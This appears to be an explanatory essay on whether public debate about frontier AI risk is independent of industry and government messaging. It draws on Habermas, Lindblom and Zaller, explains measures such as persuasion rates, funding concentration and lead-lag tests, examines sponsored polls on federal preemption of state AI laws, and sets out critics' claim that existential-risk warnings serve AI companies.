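# Is public debate about frontier AI risk independent of industry and government messaging?

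## What would it mean for public debate about AI risk to be autonomous?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier AI risk covers the large-scale harms these systems might cause, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and loss of human control over the systems. Smaller, more familiar harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's bad medical advice, belong to the wider debate about AI. Campaigners disagree about which kind of harm deserves more attention.

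Citizens forming a view of frontier AI risk depend heavily on the companies that create that risk. These companies warn of their own products' dangers, and they run and publish many of the tests outsiders use to judge those products. Industry money also funds campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of political funds fought over AI law. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, name the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the funders of the pro-industry network, Leading the Future, and tie its opponent, Public First, to Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, and describes both as promoters of AI funded largely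 by tech money. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

Those voters may have resisted an expensive campaign, or they may have absorbed years of warnings from the people who build the technology. The poll result fits both explanations, and nobody can choose between them without first deciding what an independent public opinion would look like.

The parties to this debate have very unequal means of being heard. AI companies sell the systems, employ many of the experts and lobby legislators. Governments regulate AI, but they also buy it and promote it as a national industry, and reporters rely on officials for news. Advocacy groups campaign for particular policies, donors pay for much of that campaigning, and the press chooses whose views to report. Citizens talk, answer pollsters and vote. Here, "elite" means any person or body with unusual power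 to send messages or set policy, including famous scientists and large donors as well as ministers and chief executives. One person can have several of these roles at once. NDTV Profit, for example, counts Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the AI safety advocates who fund Public First.

### Citizens who speak for neither state nor market

The classic picture of an independent public comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *The Public Sphere* (Habermas, 1974) defines the public sphere as the part of social life in which something like public opinion can form. Every citizen has access to it, and participants speak neither as business people pursuing private affairs nor as subjects under the orders of a state bureaucracy. The state acts on the opinions formed there but is not part of the public sphere. On this definition, the role in which a person speaks matters more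 than who employs her. An engineer at an AI company takes part in the public sphere when she argues over dinner about whether her firm should release a model, but not when she reads out the firm's position at a hearing.

Habermas thought that such a sphere had existed for a small educated class in eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Europe, but had since decayed. In his account, newspapers began to put profit ahead of political conviction from the 1830s. Large organisations took on political functions, bargained with the state and with one another, and kept the public out where they could, then made a show of openness to win its support. He called this "refeudalization", after the medieval lords who displayed their power before the people without submitting it to their judgement.

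He did not expect the old arrangement to return. He wrote that the idea could survive in a mass democracy only if rival organisations controlled one another and each opened its internal workings to public discussion. The two AI funding networks meet half of that demand, because they are rivals. But they work through super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums so long as they do not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC answers to its donors and has no members to debate its positions.

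In *Political Communication in Media Society*, Habermas (2006) set a standard for public debate that a modern country might meet. He argued that power is not illegitimate in itself, and that unequal means of reaching the public need not distort the resulting opinions. A company that wants to persuade has to present issues, facts and arguments, which others can use or rebut. His two conditions are that the media run by their own professional rules, independent of government and business, and that citizens can, through civil society, raise problems of their own and respond to what elites say.

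Habermas's example of failure is the American debate before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The White House framed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of a war on terrorism (framing means stressing some aspects of an issue so that people give them more weight). Habermas found this less remarkable than the lack of any effective counter-framing. Applied to AI, his point is that a company's loud warnings or reassurances do limited damage as long as someone with different interests can reply and the press reports the reply. In a later article, he also worried about social media, because commercial platforms threaten newspapers' income and many platform users seem to withdraw into closed, half-public circles.

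### Wishes that business helps to form

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described how business can influence public debate even where speech is free. His book *Politics and Markets* (1977), as summarized in a July 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, argues that business holds a privileged position in a market democracy. Executives decide on investment and jobs with little control from consumers, and governments grant much of what executives ask because they need that investment. Companies also put more money into politics than anyone else can, and they spend part of it on advertising and educational material that upholds the values of free enterprise.

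The last step of the argument is that voters' control of business is circular. Voters are supposed to control business through the governments they elect, but business has helped to form the wishes they bring to the ballot, so a government that does exactly what voters ask may still deliver what business wanted. The officers of Mobil Oil used what the reviewer presumed was not their own money to buy an advertisement against the book in *The New York Times*.

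Polls don't prove that public debate is independent, because the institutions that public opinion is supposed to influence may have shaped that opinion. Suppose large AI companies argue for years that governments should license powerful models, most citizens come to agree, and a parliament then passes a licensing law. Every democratic procedure has worked, but the companies may still have determined the outcome.

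The argument is strongest where businesses want the same thing, as they mostly do on the general merit of free enterprise. They disagree about AI regulation, and opposing campaigns cannot create circularity in the same way. They might still create it at a more general level. If both networks promote AI while disputing how to regulate it, then probably neither represents a voter who would rather nobody built frontier systems, and the debate their money publicizes is about the rules for AI rather than whether to build it.

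### Echo or sensible response

The best-known empirical account of how far people take their opinions from elites is discouraging. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) argued that people learn about politics from elites, largely through the media, and differ greatly in how much attention they pay. They react critically to a message only to the extent that they know enough to see that it conflicts with their values. To see this, they often need an elite cue, which is a signal of where a known person, party or company stands. On this account, the opinions people give pollsters largely reflect the mix of messages that elites circulate.

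According to a reader's summary of *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, even the most politically aware people are open to influence when they have no partisan reason to resist, or when little contrary information reaches them, as in the early stages of the Vietnam War. Conditions looked much the same when frontier AI first became news.

The case for the other side predates Zaller's book. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, studied the American public's collective opinion rather than individuals' wavering answers. In surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s, they found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, opinion moved by less than six percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. Nearly half of the 556 significant shifts they found were under ten points. Very few of the shifts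 puzzled them. For example, support for a military response rose after reports of attacks on American forces, and support for spending on the space programme fell in recessions.

Inattentive individuals can form a sensible collective opinion partly because their random mistakes cancel out. Page and Shapiro also appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem. For example, if 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of judging a claim correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This result depends on their independence. If all 1,001 copy one expert who is right 52% of the time, the majority will also be right only 52% of the time.

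The two positions are closer here than they first appear. Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators in the media predicted changes in opinion better than any other news content did. They also asked who funds and trains the experts, and noted that corporations pay for foundations and think tanks that groom some of them for television. A public can respond sensibly to information that somebody else has selected. Page and Shapiro therefore placed the main weakness of American democracy in the supply of information rather than in the citizens. They grant some truth to Key's line about the echo, but cite heavily publicised campaigns of the late 1970s and early 1980s that failed to turn Americans against social welfare programmes or arms control.

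Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, kept his model but conceded that his earlier book had overstated the importance of survey answers that elites induce. It had also understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape, some of which citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster. Zaller also discussed the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that presidents and candidates can get their supporters to adopt a position, but those supporters give it little weight when they make political choices. So when Republicans or Democrats repeat their leaders' views on AI in a poll, they may be following those leaders less than it appears.

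### Five parts of autonomy

Habermas, Lindblom and Zaller each point to a different place at which elites could take hold of a debate, and a single verdict of "independent" or "captured" would run these together. A debate is autonomous if its topics, arguments and conclusions would not simply change when companies and governments changed their messages. An elite-constrained debate may be lively, but it stays within the topics and options that elites supply. Autonomy in this sense has five parts:

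- Agenda: who chooses the topics?
- Content: who supplies the arguments and the facts?
- Resources: who pays for the research, the campaigning and the reporting?
- Judgement: do people test the messages they receive, and resist the bad ones?
- Effect: do the public's conclusions reach policy?

Control of the agenda is the hardest to detect, since a topic that never comes up won't show up in the polls. Page and Shapiro cite Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's old suggestion that elites may often mute the public by controlling what counts as a public problem. One group can control the agenda while another controls the content. For example, residents near a planned data centre might force electricity prices into the news when the only figures anyone has are the operator's own forecasts.

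Accepting a donor's money doesn't prove that a group is under the donor's control. Donors often fund groups they already agree with, so the test of financial independence is whether the group could survive a disagreement with its donor. Independent judgement is also different from distrust. Someone who rejects every statement by an AI company is as predictable as someone who accepts them all, and the company could steer him by announcing the opposite of what it wants.

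Effect should stay in the definition for two reasons, even though people can think freely and still lose. Habermas's public sphere exists to control the state, so a debate without consequences fails to serve its purpose. And elites who can safely ignore a debate have no need to spend money on influencing it, so a debate may look free only because it is harmless. The record suggests that the public often loses. Page and Shapiro found that when American policy changed, it moved in the opposite direction to public opinion about a third of the time. *The Universe of Organized Interests*, a textbook chapter, reports a later finding by Martin Gilens and Page that ordinary citizens' preferences had little or no influence on policy. Gilens and Page spoke of "democracy by coincidence", in which citizens get what they want when elites happen to want it too.

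Public debate during the midterm campaign seems to have been more independent in judgement than in resources. Tech money paid for much of the argument on both sides, but two-thirds of voters in the exit poll still expected harm from AI, even though two networks that both promote the technology had spent well over $100 million. The poll is weak evidence of independent judgement, because Public First campaigned for tighter oversight and may have given some voters a reason to worry. Still, it is a reason not to infer voters' views from who paid for the advertisements.

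### Influence, hostility and error

A person who follows a scientist's advice about AI can still be autonomous if she could hear the scientist's critics and might change her mind. Autonomy can't require freedom from influence, because nobody has that. Few citizens can check for themselves whether a frontier model would help an attacker break into a power grid, so they have to rely on somebody. Page and Shapiro consider it quite reasonable for people to take cues from leaders and groups they trust, provided that accurate information is available in their society.

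Disliking AI companies does not make a public independent either. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won in 2026 by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Many voters no doubt felt this unease already, but others may have picked it up from the candidates, in which case a cue from one elite made them hostile to another. There are also signs of pressure from the public on elites. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

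Whether the public is right is also a separate question from whether its debate is autonomous. Citizens might defer blindly to a company's safety team and be right about a danger, or reason for themselves from good and varied sources and still get it wrong. In *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, Hochschild starts from Zaller's thesis and answers the title question with "it depends". Her abstract proposes judging each case by an outside standard, such as whether the public's occasional rebellions against elites serve liberal-democratic or utilitarian purposes. This separates independence from correctness, whereas Page and Shapiro's idea of true preferences combines them, since they define these as the preferences people would hold if they had full and accurate information.

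Public agreement with a company needs to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose that Anthropic's leaders and most American voters both want stricter AI rules. The company may have persuaded the voters, or it may have adopted a position they already held. A serious cyberattack may have alarmed both. They may also have unrelated reasons, with the company wanting to hold back competitors and the voters wanting to protect their jobs. A single poll would look the same in all these cases. A change in the company's position would be more informative. If voters still supported the rules after the company dropped its support, their opinion had not depended on its continued messaging.

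## How can that autonomy be measured?

Researchers can measure a debate's autonomy only indirectly, by counting things that should differ between an autonomous debate and an elite-constrained one. Each of the five parts of autonomy needs its own count, and any of these counts can mislead.

| Part | What researchers count | Result that suggests autonomous debate | Result that suggests elite-constrained debate | How it can mislead |
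|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Lead and lag: whether elite statements about a risk come before or after changes in public concern | Concern rises first and elites respond | Concern rises only after elites speak | One event can move both; elites may anticipate what the public will want |
| Agenda | Unprompted worries: the risks people name before an interviewer lists any | Many people name risks that no company, party or campaign has promoted | Answers repeat the topics of current campaigns | People may have worries they cannot put into words |
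| Content | Source shares: the proportion of quotations in news stories that come from companies and governments | Other voices supply much of the argument, even when elites agree | Critics appear only when elites quarrel | A reporter may quote a company in order to rebut it |
| Content | Shared wording: how often citizens use phrases that elites published first | Citizens describe the risk in their own terms | Citizens repeat elite phrases and the arguments attached to them | Both may have borrowed from a third party; critics repeat slogans to attack them |
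| Resources | Concentration of funding: how much of a field's money comes from a few donors | Many unrelated donors | One or two donors, or several with the same interest | Intermediaries hide the original donor; many donors may want the same thing |
| Judgement | Resistance to messages in experiments | People accept well-supported messages and reject poor ones, whoever sends them | People follow the sender, whatever the evidence | People who ignore every message look resistant |
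| Effect | Policy uptake: how often majority demands become law | Demands become law even when companies oppose them | Demands become law only when companies agree | Governments may act for reasons of their own |

### Quotations and borrowed phrases

To work out source shares, researchers take a sample of news stories about AI risk and sort the quotations by type of speaker. If a sample contains 1,000 quotations and 620 come from companies and officials, the elite share is 62%. Some speakers are hard to classify, such as a professor whose laboratory runs on company grants or an engineer who has just resigned in protest. Researchers have to decide how to classify such cases before they count, because otherwise they could choose the classifications that give the result they want.

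A share of 62% also means little without a comparison. Political scientists use "indexing" to mean the news media's tendency to report only the range of views found among elites. Researchers can detect it by comparing coverage from periods when companies and governments disagree about AI with periods when they agree. If outside critics disappear from the news whenever elites agree, reporters were quoting them to illustrate disputes among elites, and a high share of critical quotations during those disputes was not a sign of independence.

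Shared wording works in a similar way. Suppose that 500 citizens comment to a regulator on an AI bill, and 150 of them (30%) use a distinctive phrase that a company had published earlier. Some may have pasted in a campaign's template letter, which would be evidence of elite supply. Others may have learned the phrase from the same scientist or film as the company did. Counting phrases also doesn't distinguish citizens who mock a slogan from those who believe it, so somebody has to read at least a sample of the comments.

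### Hearing a message and accepting it

Zaller's account of how elites move opinion fits on one line. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, prints it as:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance, given reception)

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once she has. When a message conflicts with a person's values, paying more attention to politics makes her more likely to receive it but less likely to accept it. For example, three hypothetical citizens might differ in how they respond to a company's claim that its models are safe. The most attentive has a 0.9 chance of hearing the claim and a 0.1 chance of accepting it, so her chance of changing her mind is 0.09. The least attentive has a 0.1 chance of hearing it and a 0.8 chance of accepting it, which gives 0.08. The third, who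 is moderately attentive, has a 0.5 chance of hearing it and a 0.4 chance of accepting it, so she is the most likely to change her mind, with a chance of 0.20.

The most and least attentive citizens look equally resistant to a campaign, but only the most attentive have judged its messages. If public opinion barely moves during a campaign, the public may be discerning or may not have been listening.

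*Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter in Zaller (1992), treats attitude change as a shift in the long-run odds of one answer over another, rather than the replacement of one fixed attitude with another. People answer pollsters from whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment, and a message shifts the odds by adding to their stock of considerations. A voter who has absorbed several reasons to fear AI and one reason to welcome it may still tell a pollster on a given day that she welcomes it, so only repeated surveys can show the odds.

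The public hears both warnings and reassurances about frontier AI. Zaller (1991) built a version of the model for two opposing flows of communication and applied it to the Vietnam War. Enns thinks that opposing flows change the model's result, because opinion change depends on the proportion of messages a person receives from each side, not the number. If a month's news contains 20 warnings and 10 reassurances, a person who catches 90% of it will receive about 18 warnings and 9 reassurances, and a person who catches 10% will receive about two and one. For both people, two-thirds of the messages are warnings. In American data on Vietnam and on defence spending, Enns found that the best- and worst-informed people changed their views at the same time and in the same direction. If he is right, a researcher who looks for elite influence by comparing attentive with inattentive citizens may find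 no difference and wrongly conclude that elites had no influence.

Zaller's model has also failed a test on an issue that resembles AI policy in some respects. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied the Canadian election of 1988, which was fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States, using interviews with about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. The agreement was technical and unfamiliar, and the parties disagreed about it. As the model predicts, better-informed voters were more likely to know where the parties stood: 65% of the best-informed third did, compared with 30% of the least-informed third. But among voters who knew this, the better informed were no better at bringing their opinion of the agreement into line with their party loyalties and their general view of the United States, although the core of Zaller's theory of resistance is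 that they should be.

Dobrzynska and Blais also object that the model's predictions depend on a message's intensity and familiarity, neither of which is sharply defined. A defender of the model can therefore explain any result by deciding afterwards that the message was of the kind that produces it. Anyone who applies the model to AI should record how intense and familiar the messages are before seeing the results.

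### The persuasion rate

Zaller's formula describes one person's chances. To compare campaigns, economists use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed position because of a message, among those who received it and did not already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

persuasion rate = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

*y* is the share of a group that supports the position, and *e* is the share that received the message. T marks the treated group, which the campaign targeted, and C marks the control group. y0 is the share that would have supported the position with no message.

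Suppose a group sends leaflets in favour of licensing frontier AI to some towns and not to others. In the treated towns, 40% of residents read the leaflet and 54% support licensing. In the control towns, nobody reads it and 50% support licensing. The leaflets therefore raised support by four points among all residents, which means that one reader in ten changed position. Half the readers would have supported licensing anyway, so only the other half could be persuaded. Dividing 10% by 0.5 gives a persuasion rate of 20%, so the four-point shift came from persuading one in five of the readers who did not already support licensing.

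Persuasion rates vary a great deal with the medium. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that in a 1998 New Haven election, door-to-door canvassing to raise turnout had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, while mailed cards with the same content had a rate of 1.0%. Low rates for an AI advertisement may therefore reflect the channel more than the public's scepticism.

Exposure to messaging is hard to measure, and errors in measuring it make the public look more independent than it is. People misremember what they have watched and read, so a study's "exposed" group includes people who saw nothing, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. In *Messages Received*, Bartels (1993) argued that this kind of error partly explains why so many studies had found little media influence. When he corrected for it in data from the 1980 presidential campaign, he found several strong effects, especially from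 network television news.

The formula itself is also flawed. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) proves that the usual measure does not, in general, give the true rate for any particular group of people. In the leaflet example, the first fraction describes the people who read the leaflet, but 1 − y0 describes all residents. If three-quarters of the readers already favoured licensing, because supporters are more willing to read about it, only a quarter were open to persuasion. The rate among that quarter would be 40%, twice what the formula gives.

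Even a correct persuasion rate would not distinguish good judgement from deference, so a better experiment varies the quality of the message and its sender separately. People who accept a well-supported warning and reject a flimsy one, whoever sends it, are judging the content. If they support a sentence under a company's name but not under a senator's, they are responding to an elite cue. The effects may also fade, so the timing of the second interview matters. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which a change of framing shifted support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, an effect that had shrunk to 0.41 points ten days later.

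### How concentrated is the money?

Researchers can measure how concentrated a field's funding is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. They square each donor's share of the total and add up the squares. If three donors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the money, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. It reaches 1 when one donor supplies all the money and approaches 0 when the money comes from a large number of small donors. One divided by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration, here about 2.6.

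Squaring gives large donors extra weight, which is appropriate because a group can risk offending someone who supplies 2% of its budget. But the index is accurate only if the donor list identifies where the money originally came from. If the second and third donors in the example both pass on money from the same billionaire, the group has two donors with half each, and the index is 0.50. Some funds do not disclose their donors, so this tracing is not always possible. In those cases, it is more honest to report a range.

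The index also doesn't measure what donors want. Funding split equally among ten AI companies scores only 0.10, even if all ten oppose the same law. The two networks that opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms spent broadly similar amounts, so together they would score about 0.5, just as they would if they were allies. Any table of concentration therefore needs a second column for the donors' business interests, and preferably a record of what happened to groups that publicly disagreed with a donor.

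### Who moved first?

Lead-lag tests address the agenda. The idea is that if companies talk about a danger in March and the public worries about it in April, the companies may have set the topic, whereas the reverse order suggests that they followed. The usual tool is vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the past values of several series predict the present value of each. In the simplest case, with two series and one week of delay:

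concern this week = a + b × concern last week + c × elite statements last week + error

elite statements this week = d + g × elite statements last week + h × concern last week + error

The letters stand for numbers that the researcher estimates from the data. If *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, elite statements "Granger-cause" concern, meaning that knowing what elites said last week improves the forecast of public concern beyond what is possible from last week's concern alone. If *h* also differs from zero by more than chance would explain, influence seems to run in both directions.

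A monthly poll cannot show which side moved first if both moved within the month. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, avoided this problem by using Twitter messages, which carry exact times. They sorted the tweets of members of the US Congress in 2013 and 2014 into 100 topics and compared them with the tweets of several groups of citizens. Legislators followed the public more often than they led it, though mostly they followed their own supporters. However, people who tweet about politics are an unrepresentative sample of the public.

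A deeper problem is that Granger causality only measures prediction, and a third factor may drive both series. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's network on a Monday. AI companies issue 40 statements about security that week instead of their usual ten, and a poll the following week finds that public concern has risen from 30% to 45%. The statements predict the rise in concern, but the same news report alarmed both the companies and the public. After a few such incidents, *c* will look clearly different from zero even if nobody outside the industry has read a single statement. The result also depends on who responds faster, so if polling is daily and the companies' lawyers take a week to approve each statement, the public will seem to lead.

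Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out such hidden causes, and Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, gives a similar warning about his comparison of public and congressional tweets on AI. Researchers can add security incidents to the equations as another series, but this helps less than it might because a company often decides when to disclose an incident, and the disclosure is then itself an elite message.

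When leaders anticipate public opinion, the order of events also becomes an unreliable guide to who influenced whom. Zaller's later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, but Kennedy acted on his belief anyway. Zaller concludes that the cues leaders give partly reflect their guesses about what the public will want. If a senator calls for AI controls in May because she expects voters to demand them in July, any lead-lag test will show her leading public opinion, even though she was responding to the demand she expected.

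### From opinion to law

A simple measure of policy uptake is the share of majority demands that become law, but it overstates the public's influence when companies happen to want the same things. Suppose that most citizens favour 20 measures on AI. Large companies also favour 12 of them, and nine of those pass. The companies oppose the other eight, and one passes. Overall uptake is ten out of 20, but it is one in eight on the measures where the public and the companies disagreed. Only the second figure can separate public influence from the "democracy by coincidence" that Gilens and Page described.

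Researchers also need to weight the measures by the importance of each issue. Barberá and colleagues quote the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who asked how representative a legislature is if it follows the public on minor issues and ignores it on the important ones. A count of laws would record five successes for a parliament that passed five popular rules on labelling AI images but never debated whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

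### When elites disagree

Many of these indicators work best when elites agree, and elites disagree about AI. If one company supports a licensing law and another opposes it, every citizen with an opinion on the law agrees with some company. The rate of agreement between the public and elites is then close to 100%, but it doesn't show whether public opinion is independent.

Opposing campaigns can also hide each other's effects. Suppose 1,000 voters are evenly split over the law, and each side's advertising reaches everyone and converts a tenth of its opponents. Fifty people switch in each direction, so the totals remain 500 to 500. An observer who sees only those totals would conclude that the advertising had no effect, although it changed 100 minds. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaigns would reveal who switched.

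DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two famous studies from the 1940s and 1950s that interviewed voters repeatedly during presidential campaigns and found that very few changed sides. Most became more certain of their original views. The belief that political communication has "minimal effects" then dominated the field for decades, until better designs and corrections like Bartels's weakened it. An early finding that campaigns about AI change nobody's mind therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if it relies on people's memory of what they saw.

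When elites disagree, views that neither camp supplies become more useful as evidence. Examples include a wish to stop building frontier systems, or a mixture of both camps' arguments that each camp would reject. Such views are hard to find with multiple-choice questions, because respondents can only pick from answers someone else wrote, so the table includes unprompted answers.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

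In November 2025 the US Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Two organisations published polls about it within days of each other. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had warned against preemption, commissioned a poll from YouGov. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that 57% opposed letting Congress block state regulation through a military spending bill and 19% supported it. TechNet, a technology trade association, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (TechNet, 2025) reports that 75% supported a single national policy.

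A legislator could cite either poll as evidence of what the public wants. Both results can be true, because a voter may want a national standard and still object to Congress stopping the states from adding to it. Each sponsor asked about the part of that view that supported its case. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from a group that campaigns on children and technology, reports that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. That figure is harder to reconcile with another TechNet result, in which 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI.

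The order and wording of TechNet's questions may have influenced the answers. In one questionnaire, TechNet (2025) first asked voters which country was leading in AI, then how concerning it was that adversaries such as China could be winning. It then immediately asked whether they agreed that a single national standard was important, in a statement that included a reason why. In a June survey, TechNet (2025) told respondents about more than 1,000 state bills on AI and asked whether "this fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Two-thirds were very or somewhat concerned. They might have been less concerned if the question had called the same bills local protections.

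An older poll gives some idea of how much mentioning China can shift opinion. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked respondents the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose to 33%, which the project calls a 14% increase (presumably 14 percentage points, from 19%). Some of that rise could come from asking the question twice, since the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

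Opponents of preemption also use loaded poll questions. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, told respondents that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, then asked how they would react if their Democratic member of Congress supported it. The answers measure feelings about Trump as much as views on AI law.

The Common Sense Media poll provides the clearest evidence that wording matters, because the sponsor and sample are the same for both questions. When the pollsters offered a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81% agreed. When they asked directly about the provision to block state AI laws for ten years, 59% opposed it. A campaigner would naturally put the higher figure in a headline, but a majority still opposed the provision under the plainer wording, so the sponsor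 did not invent the opposition.

Sponsorship alone is a poor reason to discard a poll. The Institute for Family Studies acknowledges its stance against preemption in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* and describes its efforts to word the questions neutrally. But even a sponsor that words its questions carefully chooses the topic and the date, and can decline to publish an unwelcome result. University polls are a useful check. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, found that 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That supports the campaigners' finding that people generally want rules, but it can't settle the dispute over preemption because it doesn't show which level of government people want to act.

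Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the field and found that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They had access to a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, but still listed a shortage of good tracking studies, which put the same question to comparable samples year after year. Without such studies, an apparent change in opinion may only reflect a change in the questions. An easy way to test for wording effects is to split each sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. The gap between the halves measures how much the public's answer depends on the wording chosen by whoever writes the question.

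### A public that had heard nothing

All of these methods compare people who have heard more from AI companies with people who have heard less. Nobody can observe a public that has heard nothing, because Americans, including those in an experiment's control group, have used the companies' products, read about their founders and seen their advertisements for years.

The persuasion formula can be used in reverse to show how much this hides. Suppose that support for a company's position would be 50% if nobody had heard its case, and that the case persuades 20% of those who hear it and do not already agree. If 90% of the control group has heard the case before the study begins, support in that group is 50% + (0.9 × 0.2 × 50%) = 59%. The researchers' campaign raises exposure in the treated group to 95%, and support there to 59.5%. They would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to detect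 that half-point difference reliably. Most would report that the message had no effect, even though the company's earlier messages had raised support by nine points.

No public unexposed to industry and government messaging is available for comparison, and the substitutes all have defects. People surveyed before the release of popular chatbots had heard less from the industry, but they also knew less about AI on which to base an opinion. Countries where American AI companies advertise little differ from the United States in many other ways, and their newspapers carry the same statements in translation. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect of a new message, but the accumulated effect of earlier ones remains a matter of argument.

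### The design that would come nearest

DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment close to what is needed to study the AI debate. A campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists decide at random which media markets would receive its television and radio advertisements early and which late. A daily survey tracked voters' attitudes, and the advertisements strongly affected how favourably voters saw the candidates. Random timing separates the effect of messaging from that of a national incident like the hospital break-in, which would affect the early and late markets alike.

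For AI, the study would need both sides of the regulation debate to cooperate. Some markets would get the industry's case against new regulation, some the case for it, some both and some neither. The markets that got both would show whether the messages cancel out. Within each market, randomly chosen viewers would see the same argument attributed to a company, a government body, an independent scientist or nobody, and some would see a version with weak evidence. The researchers would fix the wording and their predictions in advance and take no money from either side.

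Interviewing should begin well before the first advertisement, with an open question about what, if anything, worries people about AI. At the Canadian study's rate of 80 interviews a day, one day's results would be too imprecise to interpret alone, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Pooling a week of interviews in each group of markets would reduce it to about four. Repeated interviews with a separate panel would show who switches sides and whose opinions drift back once the advertisements stop. Coders would read the local news from the same weeks to see whether reporters picked up the advertisers' topics.

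National news would still reach every market, and the public would already have heard a great deal before the study began. The best test of that earlier influence is still a company's public change of position. Researchers can't arrange or randomly assign one, so they would have to keep the panel running until one happened.

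## Is fear of AI catastrophe a product of the AI companies?

Critics of the AI companies believe that, of those earlier messages, the existential-risk narrative has shaped public debate the most. According to this narrative, advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If the companies planted this fear, people who are frightened of AI are no more independent of the industry than people who are reassured about it, because both groups got their opinions from the industry.

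### The charge

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that evidence about smoking would lead to regulation. They chose to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives do something new by warning that their products might one day wipe out civilisation, instead of questioning the evidence of present harm. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its possible catastrophes.

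Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from the European Union. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the AI Act there discussed documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. European Commission papers from 2021 had not listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a public warning about extinction that AI executives had signed. In the same speech she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and a few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

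In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue that talk of AI ending humanity hides harms such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their later book calls doom a clever form of hype, because it credits AI with extraordinary powers and casts its makers as the heroes who can contain them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated the charge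 to the BBC in May 2026, saying that the companies' warnings distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

Sociologists have made a more general version of this charge. Scholars used to see public disputes over nuclear power or genetically modified food as opportunities for democracy, because they let people outside science help define the problem. Marres, Castelle, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *AI as super-controversy*, argue that AI challenges this view because the backers of large language models themselves announced that the technology was controversial and harmful. When an industry starts a controversy on its own terms, others may have little say in defining the problem. Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), which introduces the issue of *Big Data & Society* containing the paper, also mentions the concern that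 AI controversies may limit participation.

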